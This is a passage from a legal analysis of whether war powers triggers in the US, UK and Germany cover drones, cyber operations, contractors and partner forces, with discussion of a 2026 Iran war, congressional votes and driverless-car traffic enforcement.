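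Reading "armed forces" as people does not fully support his conclusion. The pilots in Nevada are people who belong to the Air Force and fire the weapons. Excluding them requires a further premise, that forces are "introduced" into hostilities only if they go to where the fighting is. That is a natural reading, and Koh made a similar point about Libya. But presidents have reported cruise missile strikes by ships hundreds of miles away, whose crews had not gone to the fighting either. The White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to the Speaker* (2017) describes American forces in the Mediterranean, "operating beyond the territorial sea of any state", striking an airfield in Syria.

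If armed American airmen run the airport in the neighboring country, they are probably combat-equipped forces in a foreign nation, and the president would have to report their arrival under the second trigger. That report would not start the 60-day clock, and it could describe a modest deployment to a peaceful country. The president might avoid even this report by hiring civilians. Dickinson notes in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* that keeping armed Predator or Reaper drones on patrol for 24 hours can take 350 people or more, many of them contractors. Contractors have reportedly fueled drones and loaded their ammunition at bases overseas, and they help with takeoffs and landings. The Air Force has said that contractors do not fly the aircraft during targeting.

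Jensen's second case has no pilot. The president installs autonomous sentries, guns that can select and fire at targets by themselves, around the same ally's government buildings. Once running, they may kill many people without any American needing to be in the country. Whether equipment counts matters a great deal here. If it does, the sentries easily meet the second trigger, which applies to combat-equipped forces in foreign territory even when nobody is shooting. The House committee's report, which Jensen quotes, explained that this trigger covers forces sent to protect or change another country's political order, or "to make the U.S. presence felt", as American guns around government buildings surely would.

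The same report also supports the opposite reading, because its examples count only personnel. Raising an embassy's Marine guard from 5 to 10 would not require a report under the third trigger, while sending 1,000 more men to a garrison of 4,000 at Guantánamo Bay would. The committee offered no way to decide how many sentry guns would count as a substantial enlargement. If the United States instead sold the guns to the ally and the ally operated them, the transaction would be an arms sale, which Congress oversees under other laws.

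The third case, Stuxnet, has already happened. This malware destroyed almost 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, and press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. As far as the public knows, no member of the American military entered Iran or flew over it for the operation. Jensen argues that if bombers or commandos had destroyed the same machines, someone would certainly have raised the War Powers Resolution. If the attribution is right, Stuxnet is a very pure example of substitution, since malware produced the physical result of an air raid.

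Stuxnet is weaker evidence about what "armed forces" means. The United States has not officially acknowledged the operation. If intelligence agencies carried it out as a covert action, a separate statute would have required the president to inform the intelligence committees in secret. The lack of a war powers report might then reflect which agency acted more than how lawyers read the War Powers Resolution.

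### The Pentagon's answer on cyber operations

In 2010 a Senate committee asked the Pentagon what would count as a use of force in cyberspace for the purposes of the War Powers Resolution. The Department of Defense (2011) answered that a cyber operation might not involve sending "armed forces personnel into the area of hostilities". But such an operation could be part of a larger one that did require a report, and the department promised to assess each of its actions individually.

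That sentence adds two ideas to the statutory phrase. The Resolution, which the department had just quoted, refers to introducing "United States Armed Forces into hostilities". The department replaced the forces with "personnel", which leaves out malware, and referred to an "area" of hostilities, which leaves out the personnel who launch the malware, since they may be working in Maryland. The department wrote only that such operations "might not" qualify, so it did not commit itself to this reading, but a lawyer who wanted to avoid reporting a cyberattack could base most of the argument on that sentence.

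The department answered the previous question, about acts of war in cyberspace, quite differently. It wrote that some cyber activities could without question be a use of force under international law, and that states must look at "the effect and purpose of the actions". So whether a cyberattack on the United States may justify a military response depends on the damage, but whether the president must tell Congress about an American cyberattack may depend on where the personnel are. The department could fairly reply that these are two different laws with different wording. The combination is still convenient for the executive, which might not have to report a remote attack to Congress even if the same attack by another country could justify a military response.

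Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2012, which affirmed that the Department of Defense may conduct offensive cyber operations "subject to" the War Powers Resolution, among other conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes the provision. As Jensen points out, an operation can be subject to a law without triggering its requirements, so the act did not settle whether cyber operations trigger those of the resolution.

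Later Congresses mostly worked around the problem by adding reporting requirements. The provision on clandestine military cyber operations in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021) requires the department to cover them in quarterly briefings and states that it does not affect the War Powers Resolution. A neighboring section requires written notice to the defense committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations. These duties depend on the kind of operation, not the location of personnel, so a remote attack can trigger them. But they only require the department to inform Congress, and they set no deadline for ending an operation that Congress does not approve.

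For most cyber operations that may be enough. Waxman argues in *Cyberattacks and the Constitution* that many American cyberattacks, and probably almost all of them, cannot plausibly be exercises of war powers, because they fall far short of the operations that have typically raised the issue. Disabling a criminal group's servers for a weekend, for example, is not a war and does not need a vote in Congress. The gap is in the most destructive operations. If the military shut down a country's power grid for months, hospitals would lose electricity and people would die, but the president could still cite the 2011 answer to argue that no American forces had been introduced into hostilities.

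### What presidents later reported

Jensen wrote that earlier war powers reports had not covered the use of drones, and that presidents treated drones as if they were not armed forces. The first claim was already doubtful in 2014, because Obama's letter to congressional leaders about Libya on May 20, 2011 had mentioned "precision strikes by unmanned aerial vehicles", according to the Congressional Research Service. Jensen also treats Libya as an operation that Obama did not think he had to report, but Obama had reported it that March. His dispute with Congress was over the 60-day clock.

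The drone strike that killed Qasem Soleimani in January 2020 is even harder to fit into Jensen's account. According to RFE/RL, the White House formally notified Congress under the War Powers Resolution on January 4, though the details were classified. An unclassified notice on the legal basis for the attack, reproduced in USIP's *White House Justification for Soleimani Strike*, begins by stating that "United States Armed Forces conducted an air strike in Iraq". This wording suggests that the administration counted a drone and its distant crew as armed forces. The White House also reported the first of the 2025 boat strikes, and its later argument for ignoring the deadline was about hostilities.

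Administrations submitted these reports without formally conceding that the statute required them, and the White House had other reasons to notify Congress about the Soleimani strike, since Iran could retaliate against American soldiers nearby. But administrations have had several good opportunities to argue publicly that a drone strike involves no armed forces. They have argued instead about whether there were hostilities, possibly because they found that argument easier to make.

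Presidents did not report hundreds of drone strikes on suspected terrorists within 48 hours. Jensen explains this by saying that drones fell outside the War Powers Resolution. But in 2001 Congress had authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and the executive branch relied on that authorization for many of the strikes. Bridgeman (2020), in *War Powers Resolution Reporting*, explains that the executive branch believes it has to cover operations under the 2001 law only in the periodic reports it owes Congress every six months. In the June 2012 report, it told Congress of "direct action" against members of al-Qaeda in Yemen, which the Congressional Research Service took to mean drone strikes. The missing 48-hour reports are therefore poor evidence that presidents thought drones were not armed forces.

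Jensen has been right about cyber operations, as far as anyone can tell. Bridgeman collected all 105 unclassified 48-hour reports that presidents submitted from 1975 through 2019, and she knew of none about a cyber operation. Presidents have been inconsistent in reporting older forms of remote force. The Reagan administration did not report shooting down Libyan jets in 1981 or 1989, but did report a similar incident in 1986. The Biden administration reported only some of its strikes on Iranian-backed groups after October 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Recent U.S. Airstrikes in the Middle East* (2024). Almost any future president can therefore find a precedent for not reporting.

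### Contractors and the Afghanistan troop caps

A government can also send fewer soldiers to war by using civilians instead. In 1973, Senator Thomas Eagleton proposed extending the War Powers Resolution to civilians whom the government sent to fight, chiefly with the Central Intelligence Agency in mind, but the Senate rejected his amendment. That vote makes it hard to argue that "armed forces" in the resolution includes contractors.

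Dickinson reports that at the height of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States employed more than 260,000 contractors in the two countries, at times outnumbering its troops there. The contractors cooked and built bases, but they also maintained weapons, interrogated prisoners and guarded diplomats. Congress had authorized the war in Afghanistan, so the 60-day clock was not at issue there. The White House did limit the number of troops in the country, to 9,800 for most of 2016 and 8,400 by early 2017, but this cap counted only people in uniform.

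| Defense Department count, Afghanistan | Troops | Contractors | Contractors per soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | about 88,000 | about 117,000 | 1.3 |
| March 2016 | about 8,700 | about 28,600 | 3.3 |

The rising ratio alone does not prove that contractors took over soldiers' work. The number of contractors fell by three-quarters over these four years, and a base needs guards, fuel and cooks even when half its soldiers have left. Better evidence comes from an Army aviation brigade that deployed to Afghanistan under the cap. GAO told a House subcommittee in December 2016 that the brigade had left its own mechanics at home and relied on contractors to maintain its helicopters. This reduced the number of troops deployed, but the helicopters flew much as before. The mechanics lost practice, and the Army paid for the work twice.

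In August 2017 the Pentagon disclosed that about 11,000 American troops were in Afghanistan, when the official figure was 8,400. The official figure had left out units on short assignments and some that overlapped as one replaced another. The third trigger of the War Powers Resolution also depends on troop "numbers", but a president could enlarge an American operation considerably with contractors and drones while the number of soldiers stayed level or fell.

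### Partner forces

In some places, another country's soldiers do most of the fighting. Congress funds this through laws separate from the War Powers Resolution. Section 333 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Defense Department train and equip other countries' forces. Section 127e lets it support foreign forces, irregular groups and individuals who help American special operations troops fight terrorism. Both sections authorize spending, but neither authorizes going to war.

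In a periodic war powers letter to Congress in 2020, the White House listed American personnel working with local forces from Lebanon to Niger to the Philippines, and said that in most of these places their mission did not include "routine engagement in combat". Presidents report many such missions when the Americans carry combat equipment. But Bridgeman lists others that went unreported, such as those of American advisers in Central America in the 1980s, who stayed back from the fighting and arguably were not "equipped for combat". In June 1984 American surveillance aircraft helped Saudi Arabia shoot down Iranian planes, and the Reagan administration sent no report. Bridgeman thinks this may have set a precedent for cases where a partner fires the weapons.

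The drafters of the Resolution anticipated this problem because American involvement in Vietnam began with advisers, and they wrote section 8(c) to address it. Under that section, an American officer who coordinates a foreign army's operations is "introduced" if that army is in hostilities, even if no one is shooting at the officer. Jensen relies on the same section for his claim that armed forces are people.

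The provision therefore weakens the executive's position on Yemen, where the United States supported a Saudi-led coalition against the Houthis. The 2020 letter describes "military advice and limited information, logistics, and other support", and then denies that this involved American forces in hostilities with the Houthis. But the hostilities test in section 8(c) concerns the foreign forces, and the Saudi air force was plainly in hostilities. The better defense is that sharing intelligence and supplies is not the same as commanding, coordinating, accompanying or taking part in the movement of foreign forces. That defense is reasonable for an American warehouse clerk in Riyadh, but much harder to accept for a tanker crew refueling a bomber on its way to a target, as American crews did until late 2018. Section 8(c) also requires an American to be assigned to the foreign force, so it does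 not apply if the only American contribution is a satellite feed or a targeting program.

### Britain's convention on committing troops

The British government can go to war without Parliament's approval. This power is limited by a convention, a political practice that no court will enforce. The Cabinet Manual, the government's guide to its own workings, recorded in 2011 that the House of Commons should have an opportunity to debate the matter "before troops were committed", except in an emergency where this would not be appropriate. As written, the convention applies only to troops and calls only for a debate, though governments have usually treated it as calling for a vote.

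A British drone strike in 2015 tested the convention that the House of Commons should have a chance to debate military action before troops are committed. In September 2014, the Commons had approved air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq, under a motion that required a separate vote for strikes in Syria. On August 21, 2015, without such a vote, a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, near Raqqa in Syria. Prime Minister David Cameron told the Commons on September 7, after its summer recess. He presented the strike as self-defense against a specific terrorist threat, separate from the campaign that the Commons had limited to Iraq, and cited his earlier warning that he would act first and explain later if a critical national interest was at stake. He did not use the available argument that the convention didn't apply because a drone is not "troops".

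That December the government asked the Commons to approve a regular air campaign in Syria, and won by 397 votes to 223. The motion ruled out sending British troops into ground combat, so the vote would have been unnecessary if "troops" in the convention had meant only ground forces. Both the government and the Commons evidently understood the convention to cover air power.

Since then the convention has weakened for reasons that have little to do with whether aircraft carry crews. In April 2016 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, told Parliament that the government would not put the convention into law or define it more exactly, to keep its freedom to act. Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syria in April 2018 without a prior vote, and Rishi Sunak did the same in January 2024 with strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. Both prime ministers used crewed aircraft. They defended the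 operations as limited, said that speed or secrecy mattered, and went before the Commons afterwards.

British law does not require a vote for any military operation, so whether to hold one on an unmanned operation is a political decision. A long drone campaign in a new country would probably call for a vote, following the precedent of December 2015, but a single drone strike would not, following that of August 2015. Cyber operations fit the convention's wording even less well, and practice so far suggests that they do not call for a vote either. In 2018 the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, revealed that Britain had conducted a major offensive cyber campaign against Islamic State. The Commons had approved air strikes against the group but never voted separately on the cyber campaign.

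### Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act

German law is much stricter. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution requires the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to approve deployments of armed forces abroad, normally in advance. Under the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, which set out the procedure, a deployment exists when soldiers "are involved in armed operations" or are expected to be. The government may act first if there is imminent danger, but it must then seek approval without delay and end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses. The Bundestag can also withdraw approval later.

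The wording of the German trigger depends on soldiers even more explicitly than the American one, but the test is whether they are *involved* in an armed operation, and the Constitutional Court has read that word broadly. During the Iraq war in 2003, German crew members flew over Turkey in unarmed NATO surveillance aircraft (AWACS). The government regarded the flights as routine alliance work that needed no parliamentary vote, but the court ruled in 2008 that it should have asked for one. Under the court's reading, a soldier who supplies information that guides the use of weapons, or who can give orders to fire, is involved even if unarmed.

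By that reasoning, a German officer who fires a missile from a drone is plainly involved, wherever the control station is, so a remotely piloted campaign abroad would need a vote. A fully autonomous weapon probably would too, since some soldier has to order its launch, although the court has not decided such a case. The AWACS crews were also close to a war zone, and the court had to judge how likely they were to be drawn into the fighting. The government could try to limit the ruling to that situation, but this would be difficult to argue when a soldier is doing the shooting.

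Under the Act, low-intensity deployments count as approved unless a parliamentary group or five percent of the members ask for a full debate within seven days. A drone or cyber unit could easily meet the condition that the number of soldiers be small, but the deployment must also be of minor importance overall and must not amount to taking part in a war. By contrast, the ceiling on troop numbers that every request to the Bundestag must include covers only personnel, so a government could respect it while sending as many machines as it liked, unless the Bundestag also limited the equipment.

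Cyber operations are the most uncertain case. German governments have accepted that military cyber operations abroad must meet the same legal conditions as other military operations, so a cyberattack as destructive as a bombing raid would very likely need a Bundestag vote. It is less clear when a smaller operation that uses only code counts as "armed", and whether soldiers working from an office in Germany count as deployed abroad. A cyberattack by Germany's foreign intelligence service would raise neither question, because its officers are not acting as soldiers and a separate Bundestag committee oversees them in secret.

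## Whether danger to soldiers is what makes legislatures act

Germany requires a parliamentary vote when its soldiers are involved in an armed operation, even if nobody can shoot at them. Congress could amend the War Powers Resolution to include a similar trigger. But a trigger only gives legislators an occasion to act, and an old argument holds that they rarely act unless their own citizens bear the burden of the war. If that is right, a statute that clearly covered drones might still do little to restrain their use.

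### From Kant to "Droning On"

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that if a war needs the citizens' consent, they will hesitate to give it, because they will have to do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. He thought a monarch who treats the state as his property may start a war for trivial reasons, because he gives up none of his banquets or hunts.

Applied to remote warfare, the argument runs roughly as follows.

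- Citizens who bear a war's costs, and whose consent it needs, restrain it.
- The most visible of those costs is the death of their own soldiers.
- Remote warfare largely removes that cost.
- So remote warfare weakens the restraint, even where the law on war powers still applies.

Druck (2012), in *Droning on*, applies this reasoning to the War Powers Resolution. When technology keeps Americans out of danger, he argues, the public has less reason to care about a war or to press Congress to enforce the statute. He calls this a "numbing effect". The legal historian Dudziak, in *To Whom is a Drone Loyal?*, also thinks that drones, like private contractors and the absence of a draft, isolate Americans from military action and undermine political checks on it. The United States ended the draft in 1973, the year Congress passed the Resolution, so most citizens had stopped facing the first burden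 on Kant's list decades before anyone armed a drone.

Kant's list also includes money. A machine can replace a soldier, but somebody still has to pay for the machine, and a war fought entirely with missiles can be very expensive. His argument depends on the citizens' consent as well as the harm they suffer. If the ruler can ignore them, it makes little difference how much the war hurts them.

Casualties can also push a country further into a war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. Wargames, checked against survey experiments on military officers, lend some support to the idea that drones help limit escalation. So remote weapons may make it easier both to begin using force and to stop short of a large war. That would still be a problem for legislative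 oversight, since it would mean many small uses of force that nobody votes on.

### What surveys about drones can show

The claim that remote warfare weakens restraint is partly about public opinion, and the record of the Obama years seems to fit it. Dunlap observes in *Drones versus their Critics* that neither Congress nor the courts showed much inclination to curtail Obama's drone strikes. Public support stayed very strong even after a 2015 strike killed two hostages, one of them American. But the executive branch could cite the 2001 authorization as the legal basis for many of those strikes, so Congress might have left them alone even if pilots had been at risk.

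Polls can't settle this question because they usually ask whether people support drone strikes, not why. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, the political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke give several reasons to expect drones to be popular. Drones protect soldiers, but they also promise greater accuracy and less risk to civilians, so someone may approve of a drone strike without thinking about American casualties.

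Walsh tried to separate aversion to military casualties from concern about civilian deaths and about whether a strike would succeed, in an experiment he described in The American Prospect. He recruited 1,248 people in the United States over the internet and randomly assigned each to read a hypothetical news story about planned strikes on terrorists. Random assignment makes this a much better test than a poll. The participants were a convenience sample, though, so the experiment is better at showing what changes people's answers than at measuring how many Americans hold a view.

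In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, a report for the U.S. Army War College, Walsh and Schulzke ask the broader question of whether reducing the cost of conflict encourages war. Experiments in this field have generally found that people support military action more when it uses weapons, such as drones, that put no soldiers at risk, as one would expect from Druck's argument.

Three later survey experiments cast doubt on this result. Leaders may choose drones when a ground operation would be especially dangerous, so participants who read that the president has chosen drones may picture a different conflict from those who read about ground troops. The researchers repeated Walsh and Schulzke's design but led participants to believe that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. Support for the attack then did not differ between drones and ground troops.

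This suggests that the earlier experiments overstated how much drones themselves increase support, but it doesn't prove that people are indifferent to casualties. The mention of weather may have had its own effects, and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. Most research on the subject has also surveyed Americans, who have little experience of being attacked by drones.

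Participants in the experiments also lose nothing in a hypothetical war, whereas Kant was writing about people who would have to fight in a real one and pay for it. Even a large effect on public opinion would not show whether Congress responds to it.

### The Iran war and the ceasefire argument

Remote warfare removes the risk to soldiers mainly when the enemy has no missiles or drones. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and ABC7 Los Angeles' *16 US service members have died in the Iran war* (2026) describes a conflict fought largely in the air, with American forces across the region within Iran's reach. Soon after the war began, an Iranian drone hit a port in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers from an Iowa-based supply unit, who were working in a building with no defenses. A seventh soldier died of wounds from an attack on an air base in Saudi Arabia, and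 six airmen died when their refueling aircraft crashed in Iraq.

By late October the Pentagon had counted 23 Americans dead and 865 wounded, according to *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23* (Frank, 2026). It attributed 11 of the deaths to enemy fire and classified the other 12 as nonhostile, including the six in the tanker crash. The public depends on the government for these figures. In September the *Washington Post* reported that the official count, then 18, might have left out at least four people (The Jerusalem Post, *US updates count of service members killed in Operation Epic Fury*). The Pentagon later revised the count.

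The first 60-day deadline fell on May 1. In a letter to Congress that day, Trump wrote that hostilities had begun on February 28, that he had ordered a ceasefire on April 7, and that American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since. He concluded that the hostilities had "terminated". His statement that hostilities had begun was an unusual concession, as the former government lawyer Tess Bridgeman pointed out at a session summarized in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*. Denying it would have been difficult with 13 Americans dead.

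The ceasefire argument must be right in some form, because if a president really ends a war on day 38, Congress has nothing left to authorize on day 60. But Trump also made clear in his letter that the war might be far from over, according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026), and the Navy was still blockading Iranian ports. The Supreme Court treated a blockade as an act of war in the Civil War-era *Prize Cases*.

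The statement that nobody had exchanged fire was also doubtful. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* points out that on April 19 an American destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, and marines then descended from helicopters and seized it. A government lawyer might answer that this was not an "exchange" because the ship did not fire back, again relying on the word from the 1975 letter. That answer would not explain the other incidents. On May 4 American forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six military speedboats. The next day, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

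The administration had precedents for stopping the clock. The Reagan administration treated its clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988 as separate events, sometimes telling Congress it considered the matter closed. Brian Finucane, another former government lawyer, calls this approach "salami-slicing". Obama also filed a series of reports on what looked like a continuing campaign against Islamic State in 2014, and Biden did the same for Iranian-backed militias in 2023 and 2024.

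In the Iran case, soldiers were in danger and the president admitted that the trigger had been met, but he avoided the deadline by arguing about when hostilities had ended.

### H. Con. Res. 86 and *INS v. Chadha*

All 13 soldiers' deaths came in the first weeks of the war, but majorities in Congress emerged only after seven joint resolutions had failed in the Senate and two concurrent resolutions had failed in the House. On May 19 the Senate voted 50 to 47 to bring a joint resolution out of committee, and on June 3 the House passed a concurrent resolution, H. Con. Res. 86, by 215 to 208. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, attributes the change to the war's growing unpopularity, the administration's decision to continue past the 60-day deadline, and the success of several Trump-backed challengers against sitting Republicans. So the deadline may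 have changed a few votes even though the president ignored it.

The Senate passed H. Con. Res. 86 by 50 to 48 on June 23. Four Republicans voted for it, and two other Republicans were absent. The resolution directed the president to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran, except those needed to defend the United States or its partners from imminent attack. It was the first concurrent resolution under section 5(c) of the 1973 law that both chambers had approved. The House had passed three earlier ones, on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020, but the Senate had acted on none of them.

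Representative Gregory Meeks, who sponsored the resolution, called it binding. States Newsroom's *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump* (2026) reports that administration officials regard such measures as unconstitutional. *INS v. Chadha* is the main support for their view.

That case concerned immigration, not war. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and the government suspended his deportation. Immigration law allowed either house of Congress to overturn such a decision, and the House of Representatives did so. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress can impose new legal obligations only by following the Constitution's lawmaking procedure, in which both houses pass a measure and present it to the president to sign or veto. The House had acted without the Senate and had not presented its decision to the president.

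A section 5(c) resolution passes both houses but never goes to the president, so it meets only part of that requirement. No court has ruled on the section. The law professor Michael Glennon argues that the Supreme Court could treat it differently from the immigration law, because the Constitution gives the power to declare war to Congress itself. The distinction is reasonable, but according to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, the Court is unlikely to adopt it soon.

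After *Chadha*, Congress created a fast track in the Senate for joint resolutions, which go to the president. The House still has a fast track only for concurrent resolutions. Anderson explains that opponents of a war who want to get around hostile House leaders therefore have to use a concurrent resolution, which probably doesn't bind the president. A binding joint resolution would have to survive his veto. With the same number of members voting as on H. Con. Res. 86, supporters would have needed 282 votes in the House and 66 in the Senate to override a veto, but they had only 215 and 50.

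The day after the Senate passed H. Con. Res. 86, it rejected a joint resolution that could have become law. Trump had berated Republican senators over lunch. Two of them had voted to express disapproval the day before but opposed the joint resolution, explaining that they wanted to leave room for his negotiations with Iran.

### The July restart and the votes through November

On June 17 Trump and Iran signed a memorandum meant to shore up the ceasefire, but Iran then attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and American forces began new strikes on July 7. Trump reported the strikes to Congress in a letter dated July 10, calling them "defensive" and "limited" but writing that American forces remained ready for further action, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that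 Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) reports that the administration regarded the letter as opening a new 60-day window.

A new clock makes sense only if this was a new war, but the enemy, the region and much of the dispute were the same, and Congress had directed the president to leave the conflict less than three weeks earlier. A report on strikes that began on July 7 was due by July 9, so even on the administration's account the second window closed in early September. In mid-September, ABC7 Chicago's *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026) still described a war with on-again, off-again missile strikes.

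Congress kept voting. The table gives the main votes, including procedural ones, beside the latest official count of American deaths.

| Vote | For ending the war | Against | Official US deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, May 19 | 50 | 47 | 13 |
| House, June 3 | 215 | 208 | 13 |
| Senate, June 23 | 50 | 48 | 13 |
| House, July 23 | 214 | 208 | at least 16 |
| Senate, July 23 | 47 | 49 | at least 16 |
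| House, September 15 | 220 | 204 | about 18 |
| Senate, September 24 | 49 | 50 | about 18 |
| Senate, November 19 | 48 | 51 | at least 23 |

Opposition to the war barely changed as the death count rose, though it should have grown if deaths drove these votes. Senate support for ending the war was highest in May and June, when the fighting had mostly paused and no American had died for weeks. On July 23, five days after the military announced that two service members had died defending against Iranian attacks in Jordan, only 47 senators voted to end the war. The drop may mean little because four Republicans were absent, but support did not surge.

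The clearest shift came in the House in September, when three more Republicans voted to end the war. Two of them, Zachary Nunn and Mariannette Miller-Meeks, represent Iowa, home of the supply unit that lost six soldiers in Kuwait. The timing suggests that the election may have influenced them more than the deaths did, since it was seven weeks away and Iowa was a battleground, while the soldiers had died six months earlier.

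Voters had other reasons to be angry. The war had disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and raised gas prices. The Congressional Budget Office put the war's cost at more than $38 billion by August 1 and expected it to add half a percentage point to inflation heading into 2027. When Representative Pramila Jayapal celebrated the July vote on her resolution, she cited higher fuel costs as well as the deaths of troops and civilians (Zengerle, 2026, *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers*). Kant's argument fits this war quite well if it is read as covering all the burdens war places on citizens, and less well if it is limited to soldiers' deaths.

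On November 3 Republicans suffered sweeping defeats in the midterm elections, largely because of frustration with the war. Sixteen days later the Senate rejected another House-passed resolution, with only three Republicans in favor, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* reports. Voters had shown their displeasure but had no direct way to force a withdrawal. The new Congress may have more opponents of the war, but they would still face a veto.

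### The boat strikes as a comparison

The boat strikes put almost no Americans at risk, so if the casualty argument is right, Congress should care much less about them. Its voting record is consistent with that. Neither chamber has passed a resolution to stop the strikes, while the House has voted three times to end the Iran war. On September 2, 2026, a year after the first strike, senior Democrats introduced another resolution, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* (2026).

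The vote margins fit less well with the idea that danger to soldiers makes legislatures act. In October 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution on the boat strikes by 48 to 51, and in December the House rejected one by 210 to 216. The same number of senators, 48, voted to end the Iran war in November 2026, after at least 23 American deaths. A resolution on Venezuela came even closer to passing the Senate, where Vice President JD Vance had to cast a tie-breaking vote to defeat it (DeCamp, 2026, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*).

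Party loyalty explains most of the voting on these resolutions. Nearly all Democrats vote for them and nearly all Republicans vote against them, whether or not Americans are dying. Only a handful of members vote differently from one operation to another. Because Congress is so evenly divided, those few can decide the result, and even a small effect of casualties could matter a great deal. But the votes don't show that casualties are why those members voted differently.

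The two operations differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of danger to soldiers. The Iran war has killed thousands of people and spread to several countries, while the boat strikes have killed a few hundred at sea. Iran can also retaliate and raise the price of fuel, which the people on the boats cannot do. The administration describes those killed in the boat strikes as drug smugglers, which makes a vote on their behalf politically risky.

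The legal positions differ too. In Iran, Trump conceded that hostilities had begun, so hesitant Republicans could point to a deadline he had missed. The administration denies that the boat campaign involves hostilities, so on its account no deadline applies. If Anderson is right that the expired clock helped change votes on Iran, narrowing the trigger in the boat campaign weakened Congress politically as well as legally.

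### Lebanon, Grenada and Somalia

American soldiers died in Lebanon, Grenada and Somalia, yet the 60-day clock did not force any of those operations to end. These cases seriously challenge the idea that a better trigger would be enough. If presidents can escape the clock even when their own troops are dying, the problem may be enforcement.

In Lebanon, Congress itself decided when the War Powers Resolution's time limit had started to run. A law that President Reagan signed on October 12, 1983, set the date as August 29 but also authorized the marines to stay for another 18 months. Eleven days later, a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American service members. Reagan withdrew the marines from the city in February 1984, with more than a year of the authorization left.

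Grenada is a weaker example. Both chambers passed versions of a measure declaring that the clock was running, though Congress never completed it. But combat troops left within about 60 days of the invasion, so the deadline was never really tested.

A battle in Mogadishu, Somalia, killed 18 Americans in October 1993. President Clinton soon promised to bring the troops home by the end of March 1994, and Congress cut off most funding for the operation beyond that date. The House passed a concurrent resolution, but the Senate did not take it up, apparently because Congress enacted the limited authorization a day later.

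Lebanon and Somalia are therefore good evidence that casualties can end a military operation, but poor evidence that casualties make the War Powers Resolution work, since the pressure bypassed the resolution's time limit. The presidents in both cases also had limited reasons to stay. Trump regards the Iran war as necessary to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons, and he has been willing to accept casualties and electoral losses to continue it.

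In 1973 Congress prohibited funding for the bombing of Cambodia, which forced Nixon to end the campaign that August. The last American combat troops had already left Vietnam, and few Americans were still dying in the air war. This counts against the claim that legislatures act only when soldiers are in danger. It doesn't refute the claim, because the public had just lived through a war that killed about 58,000 Americans, and the Watergate scandal had weakened Nixon.

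The objection about enforcement is convincing for Iran, because no wording of "hostilities" could have made the trigger clearer than the president's own admission did, and majorities in both chambers had already voted for withdrawal. It is less convincing for the boat strikes, because a ban on funding unauthorized hostilities would have little effect as long as executive branch lawyers could decide that killing people from a safe distance does not count as hostilities.

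## Human involvement as the test in civilian automation law

Outside war powers, oversight rules also often depend on whether people are involved. Traffic law and the law of the sea assume a driver or a crew. Many laws on automated decisions apply only if no person makes the decision, which makes them easier to avoid.

### Tickets for cars without drivers

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They didn't write a ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", according to a post quoted by Newsday (2025). A police sergeant said officers could cite only human drivers for moving violations, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. The procedure assumes a human driver, who receives a notice to appear from the officer and signs a promise to respond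 to it. The restriction normally makes sense because it punishes the person who drove badly rather than the car's owner.

Parking rules avoid this problem because they don't depend on identifying a driver. Drivers usually walk away from parked cars, so cities have long ticketed the registered owner, and a robotaxi has one. San Francisco gave Waymo 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) puts the fines at $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. The same car could therefore be fined for parking illegally but not for making an illegal turn in front of a police officer.

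California's remedy was AB 1777, a 2024 law by Assemblymember Philip Ting. An early version made manufacturers liable in traffic court for their cars' violations. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, objected in letters to that version (Jasperson, 2024, *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024*). Courts collect unpaid traffic fines by suspending licenses and garnishing wages, and it was unclear how to do either to a manufacturer. The council also thought traffic court was a poor way to alert a company to a malfunction. Legislators moved the process to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and the council dropped its opposition.

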